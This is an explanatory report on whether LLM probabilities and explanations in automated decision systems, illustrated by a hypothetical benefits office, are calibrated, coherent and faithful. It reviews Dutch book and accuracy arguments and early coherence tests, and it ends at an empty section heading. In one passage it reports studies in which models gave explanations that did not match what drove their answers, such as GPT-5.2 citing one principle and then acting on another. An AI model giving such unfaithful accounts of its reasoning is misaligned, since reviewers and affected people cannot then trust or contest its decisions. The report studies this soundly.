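# Trustworthy and explainable language models in automated decision systems, and the role of faithful uncertainty

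## What a language model does inside a decision system, and what it means to trust it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that computes how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a given text. Developers train LLMs on vast collections of text, after which the models can answer questions, summarise documents and judge whether a claim is true. Banks, employers and public bodies already use statistical models to help decide loan applications, job applications and benefit claims. An LLM can take over the reading involved in these decisions.

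An automated decision system is software that decides a case, or largely settles it, by combining model outputs with fixed rules. Its LLM component is the part in which a language model extracts facts, judges a claim or gives a probability. The definition includes software that largely settles a case because most tools of this kind only produce a recommendation, which an official may ignore. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and adds that the resulting decisions are no less consequential.

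Whether people can trust such a system depends partly on how often it is right, and partly on whether the LLM component's probabilities and reasons are reliable enough for how the rest of the system uses them. The probabilities may contradict each other, and the stated confidence or reasons may not match what drives the model's answers. This report is about how such problems affect the decisions that rely on those probabilities and reasons.

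An imaginary benefits office can illustrate the whole subject. It pays a housing supplement to households whose income over the coming year will stay under a legal limit. A claimant sends in a form, some payslips and a letter from an employer. An LLM reads them, extracts the facts that matter (household size, hours, hourly pay) and gives a probability that the claimant is eligible. A fixed rule then approves the claim if the probability is 85% or above, refuses it at 20% or below, and refers anything in between to a caseworker. This design is ordinary. Tajouri and colleagues describe a credit scorer that works the same way, but with a single cut-off.

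*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes this design formally. Let y be 1 if the claimant is eligible and 0 if not. The office cannot observe y. At best, it could compare p(x), the true probability of eligibility given the true facts x, with its cut-off. In practice, it compares a model's estimate of that probability, computed from the facts on file. So a refusal can be wrong for three reasons: the claimant may be eligible even though the true probability was below the cut-off, the model may misestimate the probability, or the facts on file may be wrong. An LLM component can contribute to both of the last two errors, since it extracts the facts and supplies the estimate.

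In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) argue that an automated decision system should come with a faithful representation of its reasoning so that people can trust and contest it. They also argue that in most real settings this representation would have to include probabilities. To judge these claims, we first need to know where an LLM's probabilities come from.

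### Three ways to read a probability from a model

Someone has to choose a method, called a readout, for getting the probability that a claimant is eligible from a language model, because no part of the model is labelled as that probability. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort the common methods into three groups, which apply easily to the benefits office.

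The office can give the model the statement "The claimant is eligible. True or false?" and look up the token probability of "True", which is the probability the network assigns to it as the next token. It can instead ask the model how likely eligibility is and use the written answer, such as "75%". Or it can ask the yes-or-no question 100 times and count the answers, so that 75 yeses give 75%. Repeated sampling is also the usual way to measure a model's intrinsic confidence, which is how consistently it gives the same answer. These methods can be combined. Freedman and Toni asked for a written number, but then took the five likeliest numbers and averaged them, weighted by their token probabilities. In their example, the model assigned a probability of 0.803 to "95", 0.179 to "90" and a little to three other numbers, for a weighted average of 94.

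These readouts can disagree for several reasons. Token probabilities apply to strings of text rather than to claims, so a correct answer can score low because its wording is unlikely. The results of repeated sampling depend on settings that the user picks. The most important is temperature, T, which divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities, so that a token with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/T). Suppose "True" has a probability of 75% at T = 1, which is odds of three to one. At T = 0.5 the odds square to nine to one, or 90%. At T = 2 they shrink to about 1.7 to one, or 63%. The same model judging the same claim would therefore clear the approval line at T = 0.5 but not at T = 1. Keeling and Street suggest T = 1, with no other restriction on sampling, as the natural setting. Even then, they say, no one has a good account of why answer frequencies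 should reveal a degree of belief.

A model samples its written confidence score the same way it samples any other text, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the score may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's actual state. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found signs of this in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. The models they tested tended to give multiples of five, and the verbal methods sometimes yielded confidence below 25% in an answer chosen from four options, even though a blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

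Different ways of measuring a model's confidence can give very different results. Terranova and colleagues compared four of them in 23 variants of open models, using multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities matched the share of correct answers best, followed by repeated sampling, hedging words such as "probably", and written percentages. When some of the models answered in free text, hedging words did better than token probabilities, which had become a measure of fluency. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that small models' average written confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their token-probability confidence on the same items.

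The same readout can also give different scores for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it when reading the token probability. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed. AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the written numbers stayed at 0.702. Which readout looks better therefore depends on the prompt used to read the token probability. If the benefits office had used such scores in its rule, the change of prompt would have moved the average case from the refusal band to the referral band.

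All of these experiments used open models of at most 72 billion parameters, partly because the companies behind the strongest models often withhold token probabilities. The gaps may differ in size in those stronger models, but they probably have the same causes, since the causes depend on what each readout measures.

### Certainty about an answer and the probability of an event

A confusion lurks in all three readouts. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave two models ten prompts with known odds. Told to flip a coin, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered "heads" in all ten runs, with a token probability of about 1.0. Told to roll a six-sided die, it answered "4" every time. The token probability was 0.96, where a fair die gives one in six, and adding the word "fair" to the prompt lowered it only to 0.92. Both answers are legal results, so in one sense nothing went wrong. But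 the token probability described which word the model was about to produce, and it carried no information about dice. (The prompts told the model to act out a chance event. Asked outright for the chance of a four, it might well have written "one in six".)

The same mistake is easy to make in the benefits office. Suppose a claimant works irregular shifts, and her file supports about a 30% chance that her income will stay under the limit. The model writes "30%" in 98 of 100 runs, so its certainty about its answer is 98%, but the probability it gives for her income staying under the limit is 30%. If an engineer uses the agreement between runs and feeds 0.98 into the rule, the rule approves the claim, whereas 0.30 would have sent it to a caseworker.

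Freedman and Toni make a similar distinction. "Subjective" uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's own answer, and researchers assess it by comparing the stated confidence with whether the answer was true. "Objective" uncertainty is about the state of the world, regardless of what the model knows. Following the philosopher Agustín Rayo, they define it as the probability that a perfectly rational agent would assign with perfect information about the world up to now and none about the future. Their own tests were of objective uncertainty and found frequent contradictions.

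Their example is the diet of the first inhabitants of America, which researchers infer from imprecise carbon isotope measurements in bone and from evidence about the climate. The example fits the definition poorly, because those diets lie in the past and an agent with perfect information about the past would know them. The benefits office needs only the probability that the facts in the file support, which is the p(x) of Freiesleben and colleagues. That probability depends on which facts one counts as known. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) makes the general point that people often call something chance because they have chosen not to predict it.

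### Four properties that can come apart

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims it rates as 70% likely to be eligible are eligible. A model can be miscalibrated even when it reports its confidence and its reasons faithfully. Suppose the legislature lowered the income limit after the model's training ended. The model gives each claim in a batch a 90% chance of being eligible, answers "eligible" in nine runs out of ten, and correctly names the payslips as its reason, but only 60% of these claimants are eligible. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call errors that a model makes with real confidence "honest mistakes" and see no way to fix them except by improving the model's knowledge.

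A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced them all. Freedman and Toni test two consequences of coherence. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1 (complementarity), and a specific claim cannot be more probable than a more general claim that it implies (monotonicity). For example, "she works nights in a warehouse" cannot be more probable than "she works nights".

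A calibrated model can still be incoherent. Suppose a model is asked whether each claimant is eligible and gives everyone a 50% chance, and half of them are eligible. When asked whether each claimant is *in*eligible, it gives half of them an 80% chance and the other half a 20% chance, and those figures also match the outcomes. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but each person's two probabilities add up to 130% or 70% instead of 100%. This can happen even if the model's answers over repeated runs split in the same proportions as its stated probabilities, and even if it names the right documents each time. An office that asks the first question refers every claim to a caseworker, while an office that asks the second refuses half of them.

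Faithful uncertainty, as Yona and colleagues use the term, is expressed confidence that matches the model's intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is right. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. Their standard example of calibration without information shows how a model can lack faithful uncertainty even if it is calibrated and coherent and gives accurate reasons. The model attaches 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. In the benefits office, it would give every claimant a 60% chance of being eligible and a 40% chance of being ineligible, which is coherent, and its reasons might be accurate. But it answers "eligible" in all 100 runs on some claims and in 55 on others, and the constant 60% hides the difference.

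A faithful explanation names what actually drove the model's output. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests for this by inserting a factor into the case. A faithful explanation mentions that factor if and only if it changed the decision. Suppose the model puts a claim at 30% and gives a missing payslip as the reason. The claimant supplies the payslip and the figure stays at 30%, but when a tester changes only her postcode, it rises to 70%. The stated reason was false, although the model may still be coherent and consistent from run to run, and its figures may be calibrated if postcodes predict income well enough.

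The literature uses "faithful" for several of these things. Yona and colleagues mean the match between a model's words and its internal confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) follows the common usage in work on explanations, where faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Freedman and Toni describe a faithful representation of probabilistic reasoning and then test for coherence, which is a different property because a model could accurately report an incoherent internal state.

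Yona and colleagues argue that a model can express its uncertainty faithfully even where it can't get the facts right, because its words only have to match its own internal state. This is correct but incomplete. Someone still has to decide which readout counts as the internal state, and the evidence on readouts makes that decision difficult.

### What trust requires

Freedman and Toni mostly assert their claim rather than argue for it. They rely on earlier work on contestability, and write in their abstract only that faithful probabilistic reasoning "may be essential". The argument for this claim has to come from what people need from a system like the benefits office's.

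Accuracy is the first requirement, and one respectable view is that it is almost enough. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes the standard way of establishing that a model is reliable: experts measure its track record on known cases and monitor it in use. This approach doesn't require anyone to understand the model's inner workings. A track record justifies using the system on the whole population of claimants, but it doesn't show whether a particular claimant's refusal is one of the mistakes.

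The office also needs uncertainty estimates it can use, which calibration alone does not provide. The model that always reports 60% confidence is calibrated, but it sends every claim to a caseworker. A referral band only helps if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues report that on factual questions, models usually score between 0.70 and 0.85 AUROC at this. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a score of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To reduce the error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers, each of which the benefits office would have to refer to a caseworker. With a score of 0.85, the share withheld was still about 28%.

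*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check a model's stated reasons: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The researchers tested 18 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded. A second model guessed each one's answer to a slightly altered case, with and without seeing its explanation. Seeing the explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the wrong guesses, so they do carry information about how a model will behave. Yet 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five of the models used as guessers. GPT-5.2, for instance, explained its choice in a traffic dilemma by a principle of not taking active measures, then chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians. A caseworker who reads one explanation at a time cannot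 spot such cases.

The last requirement is contestability, which means that an affected person or a reviewer can challenge the grounds of a decision and have it changed. European data protection law includes a right to contest certain automated decisions. Huang and Grote call a decision contestable when the person has enough information to demand that it be revoked. They distinguish this from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. A refused claimant has recourse if she learns that she would qualify with fewer shifts, but if the model read her monthly pay as weekly pay, she needs to contest the refusal itself.

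Freiesleben and colleagues argue that an office should, by its own standards, reverse a decision on any of three grounds. One is a misreading like that one. Another is evidence the office neglected, such as a letter showing that the extra shifts end in March. The third is disagreement about her between equally well-supported models, which leaves the office no good reason to act on the one that refused her. They also argue that the usual explanation tools, which show how an output shifts when the inputs change, reveal at most that the model errs somewhere near her case. A successful challenge may also need to reach beyond that case, because if the LLM component misreads every zero-hours contract, correcting one file leaves the fault in place. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) proposes a design in which people can contest the general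 criteria.

Freedman and Toni insist on probabilities, but these help with some grounds more than others. To show that the model misread her pay, a claimant needs the extracted facts, and a percentage adds little. She needs the probabilities for the third ground, conflict between models. With an LLM, the conflict may arise within a single model, since two readouts can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. She cannot discover this if she is told only that she was refused. If she also sees that she scored 19% against a cut-off of 20%, and that an equally defensible way of asking gave 40%, she has evidence to contest the decision, provided that the rule actually used the 19%.

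## The mathematical case for coherent probabilities

Suppose the benefits office's model gives a claimant a 50% chance of being eligible and, when asked the opposite question, an 80% chance of being ineligible. These add up to 130%, so at least one of them must be wrong. There are two main arguments that such contradictions are a defect in any set of probabilities, whatever the facts turn out to be. One is about bets and the other is about accuracy.

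### Bets that lose whatever happens

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a probability as a price. On this view, someone who gives an event a probability of 50% should be willing to buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A bettor who uses the model's two numbers as prices can sell it an "eligible" ticket for 50 cents and an "ineligible" ticket for 80 cents. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor collects $1.30, pays out $1 and keeps 30 cents whether or not the claimant is eligible. A set of bets like this, each fair by the forecaster's own probabilities but together certain to lose the forecaster money, is called a Dutch book.

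A finite list of probabilities is coherent if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes would produce all of them. De Finetti proved that the coherent lists are exactly those that avoid every Dutch book, meaning that no bettor can exploit them for a guaranteed profit.

One direction is easy to see. If such a distribution exists, every ticket costs its average payout under that distribution, so any combination of purchases and sales has an average profit of zero. A combination that made money in every outcome would have a positive average profit, so none can exist.

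The other direction can be proved with geometry. Each possible outcome can be written as a list with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't. For "eligible" and "ineligible", the only possible lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these lists, which here form the straight line between the two points. The model's forecast, (0.5, 0.8), is off that line. Whenever a point lies outside a region built from averages in this way, a flat boundary can separate the point from the region. The direction at right angles to the boundary gives the amount of each ticket to buy or sell. These bets make money in every possible outcome, because all the outcomes lie on the opposite side of the boundary from the forecast.

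This second direction makes the theorem useful for testing models. A model could pass both of Freedman and Toni's checks and still contradict itself in some other way. But Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if a search for Dutch books finds none, no other test of coherence on the same answers can find a fault.

### Measuring the size of a contradiction

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how incoherent a set of answers is. Let p_i be the model's probability for event i, and let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses a stake b_i on each event, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. The arbitrage profit is the most that the bettor can guarantee:

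ℓ(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i) ], subject to Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

The inner minimum is the profit in the worst outcome. The cap on the total stake prevents the bettor from doubling the profit by doubling every bet. Finding the largest t such that the profit is at least t in every outcome is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

Their worked example uses forecasts of a stock's return on the next trading day, divided by its usual daily variation. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities sum to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. A return in the wide range also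 falls in exactly one of the narrow ones, so the payouts always cancel. The bettor keeps the difference, about 0.011 per unit staked.

Andrews and Sarkar show that the arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent set, where distance is the largest change to any single probability. In the stock example, raising both narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 closes the gap of 0.0334. For the claimant with 50% and 80%, the profit is 30 cents on two tickets, or 0.15 per unit staked. Since the probabilities that her file supports must be coherent, at least one of the model's two numbers is off by 15 percentage points or more. The office can therefore put a minimum on the model's error without knowing the right answer, though it can't tell which number is off by that much.

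A model's arbitrage profit may be zero simply because it was asked too few questions. Any single probability between 0 and 1 is coherent by itself, so an office that asks only whether each claimant is eligible will never find a contradiction in the model's answers. Adding related questions can only raise the arbitrage profit or leave it unchanged.

Complete coherence checks also quickly become impractical, because each independent yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible outcomes, and 20 such facts give more than a million. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no one knows a method that is fast in every case. But checking every pair or trio of related claims is fast, and any Dutch book found this way is also a Dutch book against the full set.

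### The argument from accuracy

The second argument uses a score instead of a bettor. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each claim's probability and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

A forecaster who gives claim A a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6 is incoherent, because the two add up to 1.3 instead of 1. Subtracting 0.15 from each gives a coherent forecast of 0.55 and 0.45. If A is true, the squared-error penalty is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.450 for the original forecast and 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 for the corrected one. If A is false, the penalties are 0.650 and 0.605. The correction lowers the penalty by 0.045 in both cases.

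This happens because the corrected forecast is the nearest point on the line of coherent forecasts, and both possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1), lie on that line. The correction moves the forecast at a right angle to the line, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance to each truth falls by the squared length of the move, 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045.

Predd and colleagues prove more generally that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty in every possible outcome, and that no other forecast matches or beats a coherent one in every outcome. The result applies to specific and general claims as well as to negation. If a model gives "she works nights in a warehouse" 95% and "she works nights" 55%, its squared-error penalty is 0.205 if both are true, 1.105 if only the second is, and 1.205 if neither is. The coherent forecast of 60% and 90% has penalties of 0.17,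 0.37 and 1.17.

The result also holds for other scores that are continuous and proper. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. Under the Brier score, which is proper, someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 60% and 0.2425 if she exaggerates to 65%. A score that used absolute differences instead of squared ones would reward the exaggeration, since the expected penalty would fall from 0.48 to 0.47. Later work, including *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), studies exactly which conditions the score has to meet.

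The theorem guarantees a better total score but not a better decision in every case, because the benefits office acts on only one of the probabilities. Suppose a claimant's forecast is 88% for eligible and 22% for ineligible. The nearest coherent forecast is 83% and 17%, which has a better total score whether or not she is eligible. But the correction lowers her probability of being eligible below the 85% threshold, so the office refers her claim instead of approving it. If she is eligible, the more accurate forecast has led to a slower decision.

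Correcting incoherent probabilities can also change one that was already right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes an objection by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, who imagine someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads but assigns 0.7 to heads and 0.6 to tails. Every forecast that is certain to beat hers on the Brier score changes the 0.7. The sensible correction is 0.7 and 0.3. It isn't certain to beat her original forecast, because it scores worse if the coin lands tails, but it has the lowest expected penalty given the known chance. Its expected penalty is 0.42, compared with 0.465 for subtracting 0.15 from each number and 0.51 for keeping the original forecast.

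The theorem proves that a better forecast exists, but finding it requires going back to the evidence. If the office's model gives contradictory answers because one question was confusing, averaging them would make the good answer less accurate.

### Why calibration is not enough

Most tests of a model's confidence measure calibration, which is useful for decisions. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that anyone who sees only a calibrated model's probabilities does best to treat them as true. The benefits office couldn't improve its average results by second-guessing them, and it could predict those results in advance. But this guarantee covers only the best use of the model's output, which may contain very little information.

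The extreme case is the constant 60% forecast from the previous section, which is calibrated but doesn't distinguish eligible claimants from ineligible ones. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, show why the usual measure of calibration doesn't detect this. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A constant forecast puts every answer in one bin, where the two are equal, so the calibration error is zero. A constant forecast can also be incoherent. If the model gives 60% to each of three hourly wages it might read off the same payslip, the total is 180%, more than the 100% possible for mutually exclusive answers.

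A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within subgroups. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 claimants a 70% chance of being eligible, and 700 are. If 640 of the 800 claimants with regular salaries are eligible, then only 60 of the 200 on zero-hours contracts are. The true rate is therefore 80% for the first group and 30% for the second. Matta and colleagues prove a similar point using the subgroup of questions that the model gets wrong, where any confidence is too high. Their example is weaker than it seems, because no one can identify this subgroup in advance and even an ideal forecaster would fail on it. Contract type is a fairer test because the office can see it on the claimant's file.

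Calibration on one form of a question also does not guarantee that the answers to another form will agree with it. Calibration compares a model's probabilities with outcomes across many cases, one question at a time, so it does not test for coherence, which is the consistency of several answers about the same case. The model in the previous section could therefore be calibrated on both questions and still contradict itself about every claimant.

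Dragonevskiy gives a reason to expect such disagreements even from perfectly trained language models. Imagine a collection of texts by two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. Their styles tend to differ, so a text in the first style has a 70% chance of being by the first author, and a text in the second style has a 30% chance. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 70% after a prompt in the first style and 30% after a prompt in the second. A bettor could buy a ticket on the claim from the model at 30 cents, sell it back at 70 cents, and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true.

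Dragonevskiy agrees that style is evidence about who is writing within the texts, but argues that the model should not rely on it once people are using the model, because they choose the wording of a question freely and so the wording is not evidence about the claim. This seems right for the benefits office, where a developer who rewords a prompt has learned nothing new about the claimant. The proof covers only a toy collection of texts, so it shows that ordinary training can produce contradictions but not how often it does.

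### Objections to the case

One objection is that nobody bets against a benefits office, and a language model has no money to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* collects similar objections that philosophers have made about people. An incoherent person can refuse to bet. She may also meet a bettor who takes the wrong side of every bet, which guarantees her a gain. Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". Or she may be willing to accept either of two bets but not both. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus can afford to risk $2 on either bet, but would have to walk home after losing both. The entry concludes that the trouble with incoherence can't be that it leads to losses.

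A popular reply is that the bets only illustrate an inconsistency in how someone evaluates her options. This reply goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote that an incoherent person's choices would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". In the benefits office, a claimant's result can likewise depend on which of two equivalent questions a developer happened to choose, which is unfair even if no one is betting.

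Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, raises the deeper worry that Dutch book arguments depend on connecting beliefs to preferences. A person may be 70% confident of something without being disposed to act on it, so a flaw in her betting may not be a flaw in her beliefs. This worry has much less force for automated decision systems, because their designers have written the connection into the software as a rule that turns a probability into an approval or a refusal.

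When a system has several such rules, incoherence can cause a sure loss. Suppose the office approves a claim if the probability of eligibility is at least 85%, and its fraud unit investigates if the probability of ineligibility is at least 50%. If the model gives 88% for eligibility and 55% for ineligibility, the office both pays the claimant and investigates her. If she is eligible, the investigation is a waste, and if she isn't, the payment is a mistake. Coherent probabilities could never trigger both rules, because a probability of eligibility of at least 85% leaves at most 15% for ineligibility.

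Perfect coherence may also be too much to ask. It requires certainty about every logical truth, including theorems that no one has proved yet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books doubts that it is irrational to fall short of this. The NP-completeness result is another reason to think the standard may be too demanding. But a decision system usually involves only a handful of questions about each case, with simple relations between them, so these difficulties don't excuse giving a claimant 130%.

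The most important limit of coherence is that a forecaster can be coherent and still badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150%. Similarly, the office could pass every test of coherence by giving all claimants a 1% chance of being eligible and a 99% chance of being ineligible. Andrews therefore proposes coherence as a complement to other tests. Coherence has the advantage that it can be tested without knowing outcomes. The office may have to wait a year to find out whether a claimant's income stayed under the limit, but it can check the model for contradictions on the day it is installed. The next section covers the evidence on how often language models fail such tests.

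### When one number is the wrong object

Both arguments assume that the forecaster gives a single probability for each claim. A single probability can hide how much evidence supports it. If six of ten similar past claimants were eligible, the natural estimate for the next one is 60%. It is also 60% if 600 of 1,000 were, but the second estimate is much firmer.

A credal set, a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the evidence, keeps this difference. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) build one for each new case. They weight the training examples by their similarity to the case, compute the probability that fits those examples best, and keep every other probability that fits them nearly as well. The user sets how close the fit must be. If a probability has to make the past cases at least 15% as likely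 as the best estimate does, the ten cases allow anything from about 30% to 85%, and the 1,000 cases only about 57% to 63%.

Whether the office needs this extra information depends on what it is trying to achieve. Simeone derives which form of uncertainty is enough for which aim:

| Aim | What the decision-maker has | What is enough | How to act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best average result | The true probabilities given the evidence | One probability for each outcome | Choose the action with the best expected result |
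| The best average result | A fixed model that it can't change | Calibrated probabilities | Treat them as true, which is best among policies that see only the model's output |
| A result that it will reach with, say, 90% probability | The true probabilities given the evidence | A prediction set: a set of outcomes that has a 90% chance of containing the true one | Choose the action whose worst result within the set is best |
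| A reliable lower limit on the average result | A limited number of past cases | A credal set that very probably contains the true distribution | Choose the action whose worst expected result over the set is best |
| The best average result | Past cases and an assumed type of model | A distribution over the model's unknown parameters | Average over the parameters, then choose the best expected result |

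An office that cares only about its average costs can therefore use single probabilities, even when the evidence is thin. A single probability is not enough to promise a minimum standard. Simeone shows that when someone estimates an action's value from many past cases and uses the estimate unadjusted, it will be too high about half the time. The worst case over a credal set gives a lower figure that is safe to rely on.

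For a yes-or-no question with a 90% requirement, a prediction set contains only "eligible" if the probability of eligibility is at least 90%, only "ineligible" if it is at most 10%, and otherwise both. If the office refers the claims with both, it is again using two cut-offs and a referral band. Prediction sets are more useful for quantities. For example, the model could give a range for a claimant's yearly income, and the office could approve the claim if the whole range is under the limit. A technique called conformal prediction can construct such ranges from past data alone, but it guarantees 90% coverage only on average over all claimants. Like calibration, it can fail for people on zero-hours contracts.

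Caution can also make decisions harder to justify. Simeone points out that the best policy against the worst case in a credal set may be to choose at random between actions. A trader might accept that, but a public office could hardly explain to two people with identical files why one was approved and the other was not.

Löhr and colleagues' method raises a different problem, because it builds caution into the probabilities themselves. It aims to minimise the average loss among the worst cases, which can mean reporting something other than the true probability. In one of their examples, the true probabilities are 80% and 20%, but the risk-averse forecast is about 61% and 39%. The 61% may be sensible to act on, but it would mislead a claimant about the strength of her case. An office that has to justify its decisions would do better to report the 80% and put the caution into its cut-offs,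 where people can see and challenge it.

Sets of probabilities don't remove the need for coherence. Dragonevskiy restates the statistician Peter Walley's result that a list of intervals avoids a sure loss exactly when at least one coherent assignment of probabilities fits inside all of them. If the model gives 50–70% for eligible and 35–45% for ineligible, then 60% and 40% fit. If it gives 70–80% and 35–45%, nothing fits, because even the lowest values add up to 105%.

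Intervals could also help the claimant at the end of the previous section, who scored 19% by one readout and 40% by another, equally defensible one. If the office treated these as the ends of an interval, it would send her claim to a caseworker because the interval crosses the 20% cut-off. But this interval has no guarantee like those in the table. Both readouts come from the same model, and if it misread her payslip, the probability supported by her file could lie well outside the interval.

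## Tests of whether models' probabilities fit together

Researchers have tested many commercial and open models for contradictory answers. In early tests, they found contradictions nearly everywhere. In recent tests of stronger models, they found far fewer on simple questions, but still many when a model had to combine uncertain facts or estimate a probability from vague evidence.

### The first tests

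Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used a method from psychology to test GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They chose 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics, and asked each model for the probability of each event and of various combinations. They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero. For example, the chance that a day is rainy, plus the chance that it is cold but not rainy, minus the chance that it is rainy or cold, must be zero.

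The results were off in the same systematic way as people's. When a sum had as many probabilities added as subtracted, it came out near zero on average. When it had more added than subtracted, it came out too high. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models, like people, pull every probability towards 50%, as someone might who judged from a few imagined cases and a prior guess. In their formula, an underlying probability θ becomes

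(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

where N is the number of imagined cases and β is the strength of the prior guess. Suppose N is 8 and β is 1, and the office's model is choosing between three hourly wages that it might read off a payslip. If the underlying probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, the model reports 58%, 34% and 18%, which add up to 110%.

A model with only this fault would pass the most obvious tests. It would pass a test of complementarity because, with only two options, 60% and 40% become 58% and 42%, which still add up to 100%. It would also pass a test of monotonicity because the formula never changes which of two claims is more probable, so a specific claim can't become more probable than a general one. The office would notice the problem only when it added up the probabilities of three or more options. The formula remains a hypothesis, since another theory based on random noise fits the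 same data about as well. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

Freedman and Toni tested complementarity and monotonicity on a larger scale. They had GPT-4o write claims with a given chance of being true, from 10% to 90%, then removed near-duplicates and claims that no one could sensibly assign a probability, which left 517. GPT-4o then wrote a negation, a narrower version and a broader version of each claim, and the researchers checked these by hand. They kept the narrower and broader versions close in probability to the original. For example, one claim was that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Adding that they are also more than twice as tall would give a valid but useless narrower claim, because any reasonable model would put its probability near zero.

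The researchers used 117 of the claims to choose the best of four prompts and the other 400 to test GPT-4o mini and five open models (Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mixtral, Gemma and Gemma 2). To save money, they tested GPT-4o on only 100. The simplest way they obtained probabilities was to ask the model outright and average five answers. The second method added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. In the third, the model wrote arguments for and against the claim, then arguments for and against those, and rated the strength of each. A formula then combined the ratings. For the two GPT models, the researchers also tried the weighted average of likely numbers described in the first section.

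When asked directly, the models gave the narrower claim a lower probability than the original 58% of the time, and the broader claim a higher one 72% of the time. In 72% of the pairs, the probabilities of a claim and its negation added up to a total more than 10 percentage points away from 100%. Step-by-step reasoning and written arguments changed these averages by about one point at most. GPT-4o did somewhat better than average, with 66% for narrower claims, 74% for broader claims, and 59% of pairs more than 10 points off.

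The monotonicity results probably make the models look worse than they were. Freedman and Toni counted a tie as a failure, although the laws of probability allow a narrower claim to be as probable as a broader one. They did so because the broader claim in each pair always covered some real possibility that the narrower one left out. But a model that answers in multiples of five can't express a difference of two points, so some of the failures may only reflect rounding. Rounding can't explain the complementarity result, because rounding two answers to the nearest five changes their sum by at most five points.

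It is less clear how far the results apply to other models and claims. The open models were small, and the researchers had compressed them to four bits per parameter to reduce the computing resources they needed. GPT-4o wrote the claims, which were general statements about subjects such as science and history, whereas the benefits office asks about the contents of a file. The experiment is good evidence that small models of 2024 contradicted themselves, but it provides little evidence about today's.

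### How large the contradictions are

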